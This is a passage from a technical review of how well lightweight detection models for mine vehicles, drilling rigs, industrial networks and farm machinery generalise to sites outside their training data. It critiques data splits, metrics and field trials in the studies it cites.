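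In a second experiment, Song and colleagues randomly split a public collection of pictures from coal-mine drilling sites 80:20. That collection has 70,948 pictures and the same five classes as the one Essien and Frimpong started from, so it is almost certainly the same data. YOLOv8s scored an AP50 of 0.958 with the random split, while Essien and Frimpong report 0.879 for the same model with their grouped split.

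Leakage may explain part of this gap, but Song and colleagues averaged their score over all five classes, including drill pipes and grippers, while Essien and Frimpong scored only miners. The training settings and test pictures also differed. Measuring the effect of leakage would require training the same detector twice on the same pictures and changing only the split.

### How papers on lightweight detectors test them

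Leakage is hard to rule out in much of this literature because many papers give the proportions of their data split but not the method. Two more papers do the same. *CGALS-YOLO* (Huang and Huang, 2026) trains a detector to check whether miners wear helmets and carry self-rescuers (portable breathing devices). *Research on large coal detection method for mine conveyor belt* (Zhan, Yao and Qi, 2026) trains one to find lumps of coal large enough to jam or tear a belt. The table compares both with the other detectors in this section.

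| Source | What it detects | Pictures and split | Test on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | People in coal mines | 3,629, random | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Helmets and bare heads in power stations | 5,000, method not stated | Second collection, apparently after retraining |
| Huang and Huang | Helmets, bare heads and self-rescuers | 4,832, method not stated | None |
| Zhan and colleagues | Large coal on belts | 1,276, method not stated | None |
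| Song and colleagues | People, vehicles, signs and equipment | 3,081, by recording sequence | Two other collections, after retraining |
| Essien and Frimpong | Miners | 31,396, by group of related pictures | None |

None of the six reports a test in a mine that supplied no training pictures.

Wang and colleagues come closest to claiming a test at a new site. For their "generalization validation", they must have trained a new detector on a public collection of helmet pictures. They divided the collection into training, validation and test parts, and the detector had 2.36 million parameters, compared with 2.30 million for the one trained on their own pictures. Moving a detector to a new site without retraining wouldn't change its number of parameters. The AP50 was 88.1% on the public collection and 91.2% on their own pictures. This shows that the design can learn a second collection, but not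 that a detector trained in one power station works in another. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the method extends to mines, but they didn't test it there.

Huang and Huang write that their split "minimized overlap between similar scenes", but they don't explain how. They report an overall recall of 85.1%, but also that the detector mistook about 48% of helmets and 36% of self-rescuers for background. These results can hardly both be true at similar thresholds. A likely explanation is that they misread the YOLO software's standard chart of errors, which also shows the share of false detections in each class. If the 48% and 36% are such shares, the remaining 16% would be for bare heads, which is plausible.

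The choice of pictures can make a test easier even without leakage. Zhan and colleagues removed pictures with severe blur, heavy occlusion or incomplete lumps of coal before splitting the data. Their recall of 84.1% therefore applies to clearer pictures, and they tested on only 128. They acknowledge that they have not verified performance at other sites, in dense dust or under changing light. Every picture in Wu and colleagues' collection contains at least one person, so their test, like Essien and Frimpong's, does not cover empty tunnels.

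Such papers usually present a modified detector as an improvement, but it may miss almost as many people as before. Wu and colleagues' changes raised precision from 82.7% to 88.8%, while recall rose only from 81.3% to 82.2%, which means the detector found about eight more of the 854 people in the test set. An unmodified YOLOv8n had a recall of 84.0% in the same comparison, so it found about 15 more people than the new detector. Wu and colleagues preferred their own design for its better-fitting rectangles and its balance of accuracy and speed. A mine choosing a detector for a loader might reasonably prefer the one that misses fewer people, if its false alarms are tolerable.

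### Tests at unseen sites

The clearest test of a small detector outside its original dataset comes from construction. In *MMDet-Edge*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for people, helmets, vests, fire and smoke on 15,478 pictures from building sites, keeping all pictures from each site in the same part of the data split. They then tested it, without retraining, on three public collections. Its AP50, averaged over the classes, was 89.4% on the original dataset and between 82.0% and 85.1% on the public collections.

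These averages cover different classes, so they don't measure the loss exactly. The results for helmets allow a closer comparison. The detector's AP50 for helmets fell from 91.2% on the original dataset to 85.1% on the public helmet collection, and YOLOv8n's fell from 84.7% to 80.3%. These losses of four to six points are moderate, but the public collection may be easier or harder than the original dataset.

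Zhu and colleagues also tested the detector on each of three building projects after training it on the other two. It scored 86.0% on a high-rise, 85.2% on a coastal flood barrier and 84.8% on a tunnel. The tunnel is the most like a mine, and its score is only slightly lower than the others. Part of the drop from 89.4% could come from less varied training data, since the detector learned from only two projects each time.

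Zhu and colleagues also tested the new detector in bad conditions. Its score fell from 89.4% to 80.9% in low light and to 84.1% with 40% dust occlusion. YOLOv8n's score fell further, from 84.7% to 66.2% in low light and to 71.5% in dust. Zhu and colleagues combined artificial and real disturbances without saying which were which, and artificial dust can be misleading. Song and colleagues, for instance, simulated dust in their training pictures by adding random noise, which doesn't reproduce the loss of contrast with distance that real dust causes.

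Flaws in the paper lower confidence in all these numbers. It reports average losses under bad conditions of 5.8% for the new detector and 17.5% for YOLOv8n, but the figures in its table average 5.4 and 16.1 percentage points. It also still contains a drafting note that "numeric results should be filled with actual runs". The evidence that small detectors lose only a few points at a new site therefore comes from one flawed paper about construction, and mine operators should measure the loss at their own sites before assuming it will be small.

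Such a test is not difficult to design. The mine would record video from its own vehicles, label the people in it, and run the supplier's detector on the video before using any of it for fine-tuning. The video should include empty tunnels, people lying down or crouching, and the dustiest shifts. If the mine fine-tunes the detector, the final test needs video from other days and other tunnels, because results on the training video don't measure how well the detector handles new scenes.

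### Field trials and accidents

Zhu and colleagues also ran their system on three active construction sites. At the thresholds in use, it missed 8.5% of helmets. Over six months, false alarms stayed below 0.7 per camera per hour, and half of the alerts arrived within 450 milliseconds. A site with ten cameras could therefore get up to 70 false alarms in a ten-hour shift. Each computer processed just over 3,000 pictures a day, or about one every 29 seconds. This false alarm rate would not apply to a loader, whose camera takes many pictures each second and has far more chances to raise a false alarm.

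They say the system contributed to a 22% fall in safety incidents, but give neither the number of incidents nor the details of the comparison. Incidents can fall for other reasons, such as a quieter phase of construction or workers behaving more carefully because they are on camera. A convincing trial would compare similar sites with and without the system over the same period.

Accident reports are a poor guide to how camera models fail, because proximity detection often works without a camera. US coal mines use magnetic fields, not learned models, to detect people near continuous mining machines, which cut coal from the face. The field surrounds the machine, and each miner wears a device that measures its strength. The machine gives a warning or stops when the reading indicates that the miner is too close. A death beside a machine with proximity detection is therefore not, by itself, evidence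 that AI failed, since the miner may not have been wearing the device, or nearby metal and power cables may have distorted the field.

Investigators would need the frames from the seconds before the collision, the model's scores, the threshold in force and a record of any brake commands to attribute an accident to a camera model. If the model gave the person a score of 0.42 against a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed them. If the score was 0.9 and the loader kept moving, the fault lies in the alarm, the driver's response or the brakes. If the mine stores only alarms, investigators cannot tell a missed person from an empty tunnel, because neither creates a log entry.

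## Detecting leaks, well kicks and equipment faults in energy

Many hazards in energy production begin out of view of cameras, such as inside a pipeline, a turbine bearing or an oil well, so task models detect them from streams of sensor data instead of images. Researchers have tested some of these models on wells and networks that were not in the training data. The results ranged from a modest loss of accuracy to complete failure.

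A well kick is a flow of oil, gas or water from the rock into a well during drilling. It happens when the pressure in the rock exceeds that of the drilling mud, the heavy fluid that crews pump through the well. If the crew reacts too late, a kick can become a blowout, an uncontrolled release that can kill people on the rig.

The mud flows down the drill pipe and back up around it into tanks called pits. During a kick, more mud comes out of the well than goes in, and the pit level rises. A kick detector reads several such signals at once. Every few seconds, software gives the model the latest few minutes of readings, called a window, and the model returns a score for "kick".

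### How normal readings change

A pit level or vibration reading means little unless you know what is normal for that equipment at that moment, whereas a miner is recognizable as a person in any tunnel.

Sensor readings slowly drift from the true value as parts wear or clog. Suppose a rig pumps 2,000 litres of mud a minute into a well, and an alarm sounds when the outflow meter reads 2,100. If the meter reads 3% low, the alarm sounds only when about 165 litres a minute are entering from the rock. If it reads 3% high, 39 litres a minute are enough, and ordinary fluctuations will cause false alarms. A model that looks for trends can ignore a constant error, but a steady upward drift produces a trend even when the true flow is constant.

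Routine operations can also produce readings that resemble a kick or a leak. When a crew stops the pumps to add a length of pipe, mud drains back from the surface pipes and the pit level rises, much as it does in a kick. When an operator raises the pressure in a gas pipeline, more gas enters than leaves for a while because the pipe stores the difference, which can look like a leak. In a conference presentation, Detao Zhou of the China University of Petroleum reported 96.26% accuracy for a kick detector on data from 35 wells. Accounting for conditions such as pump stoppages cut its false alarm rate by 9.58%.

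Maintenance, such as replacing a pump or a bearing, can abruptly change a plant's normal readings. Every later window may then differ from the training data, even though nothing is wrong with the plant.

### Training on simulated and staged accidents

Real accidents are too rare to provide many training examples. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras publishes 3W, a collection of well events named for its three sources: real, simulated and hand-drawn records. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (2025) explains that the simulated records fill gaps where real events are scarce. The collection now covers 42 real wells and 10 types of event, according to *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*.

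Researchers can also stage a kick. *Deep learning based early warning methodology for gas kick of deepwater drilling* trained its networks on data from a pilot-scale rig into which researchers injected air at controlled rates. Such data contain real sensor noise, but cover only the inflows that someone chose to stage. A simulator is cheaper but less like a working rig. *Machine Learning Methods for Kick Detection* (2023), a University of Calgary thesis, used a drilling simulator for both its training and test data. A good score then shows that the model can detect simulated kicks, but the simulation won't include a sticking flowmeter unless someone programs one.

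Training on synthetic pictures can help models detect spills. For *SynSpill*, Baranwal, Voelker and colleagues (2025), some of them at Siemens Energy, used an image generator to create 2,000 pictures of factory scenes. A person marked plausible places for a leak, such as a valve, and the generator painted in a spill. Adding these pictures to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on real factory pictures from 0.34 to 0.66.

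YOLOv11, a small detector trained on the synthetic pictures and others from the web, reached an AP50 of 0.81 on web pictures and 0.64 on 100 pictures from real factories. The gap could be larger at a new site, because the training data may already have resembled the test site. Baranwal and colleagues used 150 factory pictures to set the style of the synthetic scenes and took their factory test pictures from a set of 150, which may be the same set.

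Another approach needs no accident data. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar readings poorly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

*Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) compared an autoencoder with a model trained on labelled jams, testing each on drills it had not been trained on. The model trained on jams had an F1 score of zero on several of the 17 drills, so it detected none of their jams. The autoencoder did better overall and scored close to 1 on several drills. But an autoencoder responds to anything unusual, so a newly fitted pump could set it off as easily as a fault.

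### One kick detector on a new well

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent early kick recognition via knowledge-guided Bi-LSTM*, used records of ten kicks, each from a different well in the same oilfield. They trained a model on eight wells, used a ninth to choose its settings and tested it on the tenth, TE1.

The study used four of the 25 available signals: the outflow of mud, the volume in the pits, the pressure at which mud enters the drill pipe, and the drilling speed. The sensors took a reading every five seconds, so each window of 30 readings covered two and a half minutes.

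The first model was a Bi-LSTM, a standard network for time series that reads each window forwards and backwards. Its accuracy approached 100% on the training wells but fell to 90.0% on TE1. It missed 36 of the 242 windows that belonged to the kick (a recall of 85.1%) and raised no false alarms.

The kick began at 16:44:36 and the model's alarm came at 16:48:16, a delay of 3 minutes 40 seconds. A new window began every five seconds, so the 36 missed windows add up to three minutes, and most of them probably came right at the start. A warning is most useful then, but the signs are also faintest because the outflow rises only slightly at first. Recall counts these early windows the same as later ones, when the kick is obvious.

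Wang and colleagues then changed the training loss to emphasize the early windows:

L = −Σ_normal s² log(1 − s) − Σ_kick w_j log s + 0.01 Σ θ²

w_j = 1 + 2e^(−0.01(j − 1))

Here s is the model's score for "kick", j counts the windows since the kick began and θ stands for the model's parameters. The weight is 3 for the first kick window and falls to about 1.7 after 100 windows, or roughly eight minutes. For normal windows, the factor s² almost removes the penalty when the model is right. A normal window with a score of 0.1 keeps 1% of its usual penalty, and one with a score of 0.8 keeps 64%. The last term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the model from memorizing the training wells.

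They also added a small network that made the model give the most weight to the outflow. With both changes, accuracy on TE1 rose to 95.3% and recall to 93.0%, and the alarm came at 16:46:30, less than two minutes after the kick began.

This is a useful gain, but the test is very small. All 242 kick windows come from one kick, so a recall of 93% does not mean the model would detect 93 of the next 100 kicks. The normal part of the record lasts only about ten minutes. A model that averaged two false alarms an hour would have a 72% chance of raising none in that time. Wang and colleagues also show a stretch of normal drilling with trends like those of a kick.

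The improved model also scored higher on TE1 than on the training wells, where its accuracy was about 90%. TE1 may therefore be an easy well, and one well is not enough to estimate how much accuracy the model would typically lose.

Two details of the data could also affect its use on another rig. The researchers scaled each signal between its lowest and highest values, but their formula doesn't show whether those values came from the training wells or from the full record of TE1. A live system would not have the highest value of a kick that has just begun. The outflow meter gave a percentage of an unknown maximum flow, so the researchers couldn't compare outflow directly with inflow, and a reading of 60% could represent different flows on two rigs.

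### Larger losses and better results

An earlier test on two wells from one oilfield found a much larger loss. *Transfer Forest* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used ten minutes of readings to predict whether a kick would occur in the next ten. Six models trained on data from the first well scored between 87.5% and 91.2% on test data from that well, and between 61.0% and 75.5% on the second.

About 65% of the second well's samples were normal, so a program that always answered "no kick" would be correct about 65% of the time. Five of the six models did no better.

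The scores on the first well may also be too high. Consecutive windows share almost all their readings, so a random split would put nearly identical windows in both the training and test sets, as with video frames. Fu and colleagues do not say whether they split the windows at random.

Their choice of inputs may explain the drop. They used 56 signals, including well depth. A model trained on a single well can learn the depths at which its kicks happened, which doesn't help it detect kicks in the next well. Wang and colleagues excluded depth because it has no inherent link to kicks.

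Training an added layer on labelled data from the second well raised the best model's accuracy from 75.5% to 80.1%. But a crew starting a new well would have no kicks to label, so Fu and colleagues also tried combining normal samples from the second well with 800 kick samples from the first. Accuracy rose from 68.3% with 200 normal samples to 77.8% with 2,000, or about 40 minutes of data.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the model had only a 0.56 chance of scoring a random kick sample higher than a random normal one, and guessing would give 0.5.

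More varied training data may help. *Intelligent Monitoring of Lost Circulation Risk Based on Shapelet Transformation* (2025) covers the opposite of a kick: mud escaping from the well into the rock. The researchers used data from seven wells in western and southwestern China, never split a well between the training and test data, and added synthetic events to the training data. The best model reached 84.7% accuracy on the test wells with raw readings, and 91.2% when it was instead given measures of how closely the readings matched short patterns typical of normal drilling or mud loss.

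The system also updates itself during use by adding its own high-confidence predictions to its training data. This helps it adapt to changing conditions, but if the model confidently labels a slow loss of mud as normal, the update reinforces the mistake.

In another case, accuracy barely fell. *Evaluation and Remediation of Data Quality for Drilling-Fluid Property Online Monitoring* reports that a model warned correctly of 21 of 22 cases of carbon dioxide contaminating the mud (95.5%) and was 94.5% accurate in a separate test across wells. Manual monitoring scored 75% and 70%. The reported false alarm rate of 0.4% is harder to accept, because it supposedly uses the 22 events as its denominator, and a single false alarm would then give 4.5%.

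These tests do not establish how much accuracy a model typically loses on a new well. The loss may depend on the distance between sites. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), which concerns harmful vibration in drill pipes, notes that models often work on wells in the same field as the training data but lose significant accuracy elsewhere. However, the two wells that Fu and colleagues used were in the same oilfield, so training on one well does not guarantee accuracy on another in the same field.

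Other sensor models have not been tested at a second site. *Interpretable Graph–Temporal–Spectral Fusion for Precursor-Related Anomaly Detection in Underground Mine Sensor Networks* presents a gas-hazard model built on data from one coal face, and notes that it still needs testing with other mines, ventilation and sensor layouts. The paper also uses point adjustment, a common scoring method for time series that counts every reading in a real event as detected if the model flags any of them. A model that flags only the last minute of an hour-long event would therefore get full credit for the hour.

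### Small models on unfamiliar industrial networks

A July 2026 experiment on cyberattacks against industrial computer networks, rather than leaks or other physical hazards, shows how badly a small model can fail at a new site. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four models of 5 to 8 kilobytes to recognize attack traffic on one network. They then tested the models, without retraining, on data from two other networks, Gotham and WUSTL. The table gives F1 scores, with the natural proportion of attacks kept in the two new datasets.

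| Model | Home network | Gotham | WUSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Simple neural network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |

Attacks made up 7.3% of the WUSTL traffic, so a program that flagged everything as an attack would have an F1 score of about 0.136. All four models scored slightly lower. The decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks, but it flagged about 99% of all traffic to do so.

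Hakim and colleagues traced much of the failure to a shortcut involving network ports, the numbers that help direct traffic to the right program. Earlier research had shown that models can memorize the port numbers used in one dataset's attacks, so the team replaced the numbers with four broad categories. The models came to depend on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential input was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attacks in the training dataset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

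WUSTL also lacked four of the sixteen inputs, which the researchers filled with zeros. That may have worsened the results on WUSTL, but it cannot explain the failure on Gotham. The experiment included no large models, so it does not show that small size caused the failure.

Training on some data from the new network helped two of the models. The LSTM's score rose to 0.585 with 2,961 labelled Gotham samples, but fell back to 0.429 with 14,805. The decision tree needed all 14,805 to improve from 0.170 to 0.638. The simple neural network improved very little, and the convolutional network did not improve. The comparison slightly favours the tree because the researchers retrained it on the old and new data together. They trained the neural networks further on the new data alone.

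Results were better for a different pair of networks. In *DEA-IDS*, a model moved to a network of medical devices wrongly flagged 55% of harmless traffic. Using a small number of labelled samples from that network cut this to 17%, which would still produce more alarms than a person could check.

A model that uses physical sensor data could learn similar shortcuts, such as relying on the usual pit level on one rig. Engineers can look for these shortcuts by checking which inputs most influence the model and whether those inputs behave the same way at a new site.

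### Evidence from working sites

There is little published evidence from systems in daily use. *Sensing While Drilling and Intelligent Monitoring Technology*, a 2025 review, describes a neural network from Memorial University of Newfoundland that gave alerts within five minutes of a kick when applied to four offshore wells. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* states that newer monitoring tools "have not been proven in the field". It adds that new kick detectors often fail to handle missing or poor measurements, and that without field tests such problems stay hidden until the system is in use.

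An operator could start by running a model for several months and recording its alarms without showing them to the crew. Kicks might be too rare in that time to measure recall, but normal drilling, pump stoppages and repairs would give a realistic false alarm rate. That rate matters especially in control rooms where staff already face floods of alarms.

In 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which asks developers to consider the consequences if such a model fails. It also looks at how much the system can do without a person. By these criteria, a model that suggests inspecting a pump needs less scrutiny than one that can shut down the pump by itself, even if both use the same network and vibration sensor.

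## Detecting people and animals in fields

A field can go from bare soil to tall maize to stubble in one year, while a mine tunnel looks much the same year-round. A tractor's person detector keeps the same parameters through these changes unless someone retrains it. Its mistakes can kill people, and *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) cites an older US survey in which run-overs caused nearly a quarter of tractor-related deaths.

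### Why farmland is hard for a fixed model

In an orchard, branches hide a picker from the side and weeds hide the legs. A driverless tractor often has to push through branches that may have someone behind them. A car can treat anything that sticks up from the road as an obstacle, but a mower can't, because its job is to drive over tall grass, as Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues point out in *FieldSAFE* (2017).

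The same problem limits lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers mount it above the crop so that the plants don't keep stopping the machine. On the Grillon, a two-tonne French weeding rover, the lidar sits 80 centimetres above the ground and misses anything shorter, such as a person lying down.

Falling leaves change the colours and textures of the whole scene. Strong sun casts deep shadows, and foliage moving in the wind can cause errors in software that looks for motion. Mud on a lens blurs the same part of every frame, and a driverless tractor may work for hours with nobody to wipe it off.

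Slopes and furrows tilt a vehicle's camera. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the ground, with the top edge of its picture at the horizon. If the front wheels drop and tilt the camera down by 5 degrees, the top edge meets level ground about 34 metres ahead, and anyone standing farther away is out of the picture. The picture also cuts off the head and shoulders of an adult standing 20 metres away.

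Street pictures mostly show people standing or walking, but farm workers also crouch, bend over, climb ladders and sometimes fall. Children cover fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and low crops hide more of their bodies.

### Known objects or anything unusual

A known-class detector detects objects from a fixed list, such as people and cows. Each class needs many labelled pictures, so the list usually covers only the most common objects, according to *Anomaly Detection for Agricultural Vehicles Using Autoencoders*. If nobody labelled any fawns, the detector may miss one lying in the grass and let a mower drive at it. The detector can also raise a false alarm by mistaking a fence post for a person.

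An anomaly detector, such as the autoencoder used on drills, flags anything that differs from the normal field. It can be trained without pictures of fawns, but it may also flag a shadow or an unfamiliar weed, and it can miss an animal whose colours match the crop. It doesn't identify what it finds, so the tractor has to stop for a plastic bag as well as a child. A later section covers general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

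Some systems combine a detector for known classes with an autoencoder that labels other objects "unknown". The detector described in *Framework for environment perception* covers seven classes, all of them farm machines, machine parts or bales. People aren't included, so detecting a person depends entirely on the autoencoder.

### People in orchards

The largest early test came from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. Between 2013 and 2015, Pezzementi and colleagues filmed eleven people from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and from a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. They labelled 76,662 pictures with people in them and added 19,262 without. They used mannequins in place of people falling or lying in the tractor's path.

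The researchers kept all videos of a person in a given outfit in the same part of the data split, but the training and test pictures still came from the same two orchards.

Each detector's score was the share of people it found, averaged over several overlap requirements and several false-alarm rates, from one false alarm in ten pictures to one in a thousand. At 7.5 pictures a second, even the strictest rate would mean a false alarm about every two minutes, so a real tractor would need further filtering.

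The table compares the researchers' detector, MFC, with RPN+BF, which was then the leading method on a standard test of street pictures. Both were trained on the orchard pictures.

| People in the test pictures | MFC | RPN+BF |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% visible | 67.3% | 52.1% |
| 30–70% visible | 47.2% | 31.8% |
| Less than 30% visible | 16.8% | 9.9% |
| Small in the picture | 47.6% | 15.7% |
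| Falling, lying down or on a ladder | 41.1% | 14.0% |

Both detectors are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The pattern is still worrying, because someone who has fallen can't move out of the way. MFC also detected moving people more often (70.4%) than people who stayed in one place (56.4%), partly because plants hid the moving people less.

Pezzementi and colleagues also trained MFC on one orchard and tested it on the other. The version trained on orange trees scored 52.0% among oranges and 43.4% among apples. The version trained on apple trees scored 61.1% among apples and 41.9% among oranges. Training on both raised the scores to 59.1% among oranges and 65.8% among apples, although some of that gain may come from training on more pictures.

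Adding data from another orchard helped, but adding city street pictures to the orchard data lowered the overall score slightly, from 59.4% to 57.0%.

The choice of orchard mattered even more for unusual poses. The version trained on orange trees found only 13.0% of people who were falling, lying down or on ladders, while the one trained on apple trees found 37.6%. About one in 17 of the orange pictures and one in six of the apple pictures showed such poses. The comparison is biased towards the apple version, because most unusual poses in the test probably came from the apple orchard too.

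### Two tests in Danish grass fields

FieldSAFE, the dataset from Kragh and colleagues, contains about two hours of recordings from a tractor mowing one field in Denmark on 25 October 2016. The tractor carried ordinary and thermal cameras, lidar and radar. It drove among mannequins, barrels and rocks while four people walked across its path and sometimes sat or lay down.

This is useful for comparing sensors, but data from one field on one day can't show how well a detector works in another season. None of the listed obstacles are animals, either. *Multi-Modal Obstacle Detection in Unstructured Environments with Conditional Random Fields* (2017) includes cows, filmed in Australia, but has only 120 labelled frames, spread across a dairy paddock and several kinds of orchard.

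DeepAnomaly, an anomaly detector from the same Danish university, makes use of how uniform a grass field looks. Christiansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *DeepAnomaly*, took a network trained on everyday pictures and recorded how strongly its features responded in 56 pictures of the field. For each feature i, they calculated the average response μ_i and the standard deviation σ_i. The anomaly score M of a new patch with responses x_i follows from

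M² = Σ (x_i − μ_i)² / σ_i²

Suppose one feature averages 2 on grass with a standard deviation of 0.5. A patch with a response of 5 is six standard deviations away and adds 36 to the sum. In a field full of weeds and shadows, the standard deviation might be 3, and the same patch would add only 1. The method therefore needs a uniform field, as Christiansen and colleagues acknowledge.

DeepAnomaly reached an F1 score of 0.720 for detecting people in 48 test pictures, while Faster R-CNN, the best of four known-class methods, scored 0.562. DeepAnomaly was also about seven times as fast and more reliable at finding people 45 to 90 metres away.

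The comparison favors DeepAnomaly in two ways. It had learned the background from the same field it was tested on, while the other models had no training on that field. Christiansen and colleagues also chose its design by testing 460 configurations on the same 48 pictures. They defend using the same field by arguing that a tractor could learn each field before working in it. But someone has to make sure that no person or animal is in view while the model learns, or it may treat them as normal.

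### Moving to another crop

Recent studies of farm obstacle detection seldom test a detector on a crop it wasn't trained on. One exception is *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues, 2026), which trained anomaly detectors on 5,400 obstacle-free pictures from rapeseed fields and tested them on 3,000 other pictures from rapeseed fields and 7,800 from maize fields.

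The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that a random picture with an obstacle gets a higher anomaly score than a random picture without one. Guessing would give 0.5. VMTAD is the researchers' own method, in a large version (B5) and a small one (B0).

| Detector | Rapeseed | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.977 | 0.917 |
| VMTAD-B5 | 0.973 | 0.880 |
| GeneralAD | 0.960 | 0.884 |
| VMTAD-B0 | 0.950 | 0.823 |
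| SimpleNet | 0.938 | 0.919 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.775 | 0.640 |

SimpleNet ranked fifth on rapeseed but first on maize, so a farm that chose a detector by rapeseed score alone would have missed the top scorer on maize. The small version of VMTAD also lost more than the large one.

Like an autoencoder, VMTAD flags what it reconstructs poorly, but it also uses earlier frames to allow for the rover's movement. Each frame's score is the highest anomaly score anywhere in the picture, so a single small shadow on the maize field could look like an obstacle. Biardeau and colleagues suggest that the method learns a narrow definition of normal, and the rapeseed pictures contained no such shadows.

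The small version takes 14 milliseconds per picture and the large one 64, but this difference barely changes the rover's stopping distance. At its top speed of 1.2 metres per second, the rover stops within 57 centimetres with the small version and 63 with the large one. The camera, data links and brakes account for most of that distance. Saving six centimetres does not seem to justify the loss of accuracy on maize.

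The study used the same rover and camera throughout, in fields near one French village, so the results may not carry over to another farm. Most of the obstacles were objects such as tarpaulins, posts and hoses, and people appeared only occasionally. Like AP50, AUROC doesn't measure performance at the threshold in use.

A known-class detector may also do badly in new surroundings because of the pictures added to prepare it for them. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an older network trained on street pictures to recognize people. The researchers added orchard pictures that showed no people to its training data. The network then seemed to raise no false alarms but missed many people, possibly because it had learned from those pictures not to detect people in orchards.

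Newer datasets include more of the relevant poses but are still small. *FrustumFusionNets* (2025) presents 1,295 frames recorded from a tractor, with people sitting, squatting and leaning. Weed researchers have more data. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) uses seven public datasets to test detectors on farmland that wasn't in their training data. The same design would suit person detection if farms shared enough labelled pictures of people.

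A test has to run for months to measure the effect of weather. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, built an outdoor stand in Germany that moves a child-sized dummy through the area a sensor is supposed to watch. The test runs every three hours, day and night, and again when rain or fog arrives. Every six milliseconds, a computer records the dummy's position and whether the sensor detects it. This produces a map of where detection fails in each kind of weather.

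Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems for the stand, including stereo cameras, radar and lidar. The published example is a lidar, so it doesn't show how a learned model would perform. The method would also work for a learned model and could compare two versions of it under similar conditions.

### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Independent tests of finished products are rare, but researchers have run them on robotic lawn mowers. In 2020, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues drove 18 models at dead hedgehogs of four sizes, each in three positions (*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, 2021). No mower turned away before touching the animal in any of the 216 runs, even though some had cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected the young hedgehogs under 200 grams at all.

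Some mowers stopped or turned after a light touch, while others cut the animal badly. A camera on a machine is therefore not evidence that the machine recognizes animals. The tests took place in daylight, but hedgehogs are active at night, when cameras are less effective.

In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models, none of which had a camera. One mower turned away without touching the hedgehog, which would have counted as a success in a single-run test, but it drove over the animal when they repeated the run. They suspect that on the first run the mower had reacted to something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test.

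A proposed standard test for mowers uses hedgehog dummies of two sizes, each in three positions, with 20 runs per position. A mower would fail if it injured the dummy in any of the 120 runs. To earn a "safe" label, it would also have to complete every run without driving over the dummy.

The tests partly relied on industry. In 2023 STIHL and Husqvarna supplied mowers, and 17 of the 19 models ran in a hall at Husqvarna's headquarters. But the researchers published results for each model by name, including the injuries. Dead hedgehogs also don't run away or curl up, so the researchers chose the dummies' positions based on observations of live animals facing a disarmed mower.

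A similar test for tractors could use dummies of children and of adults lying in a standing crop.

### Driverless tractors on sale

John Deere sells tractors that can till a field with nobody on board. The farmer maps the field in advance, drives the tractor there, adjusts the tillage tool and leaves (AgriNews, *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers*, 2025). Farmers or dealers can install the camera kit themselves.

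Sixteen cameras on the cab roof cover the tractor and the tool behind it, according to DTN's *Deere Offers New Autonomous Upgrades* (2025). John Deere says the software needs about 100 milliseconds to decide whether the ground is safe to drive over. At 10 km/h, the tractor travels about 28 centimetres in that time. Neither figure measures how often the system misses a person.

According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor*, the software on Deere's first autonomous tractor used five broad classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects, and the tool attached to the tractor. Large objects included vehicles, animals, buildings and rocks, so the software didn't have to tell a cow from a boulder before stopping. Paired cameras measured the distance.

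Software that uses broad classes can still make dangerous errors. It could mistake a person lying in stubble for ground, or someone standing beside the plough for part of the plough, which the tractor is meant to ignore. Farmers are more familiar with the opposite error, where the software mistakes something harmless for a person. Precision Farming Dealer's *6 Lingering Questions About John Deere's Autonomous Tractor* asks how the machine would tell a six-foot weed from a six-foot man.

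After a detection, the tractor stops and someone looks at the pictures. In 2023 Deere bought SparkAI, a company whose staff review such cases remotely. Miller (2023) explains in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* that a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm and restart the tractor without notifying the farmer at the time. The farmer decides how to handle real obstacles and receives a report of the stops after the job.

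This review makes false alarms less disruptive, so Deere can use a cautious detector that stops often. It can't catch a person the detector misses, because the tractor doesn't stop and no reviewer gets a picture. A reviewer can also make the same mistake as the model. For instance, they could overlook someone almost hidden by weeds, dismiss the stop and restart the tractor towards that person.

The farmer can watch the cameras from home, but that protects people only while the farmer is watching. A later section covers the rules on supervising driverless tractors.

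### Missing incident data

Public reports of autonomous tractors hitting people are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that the tractors are safe. In a presentation on the website of California's Department of Industrial Relations, Shutske notes that new machines have no injury history. Data systems have only recently begun to record incidents with farm robots.

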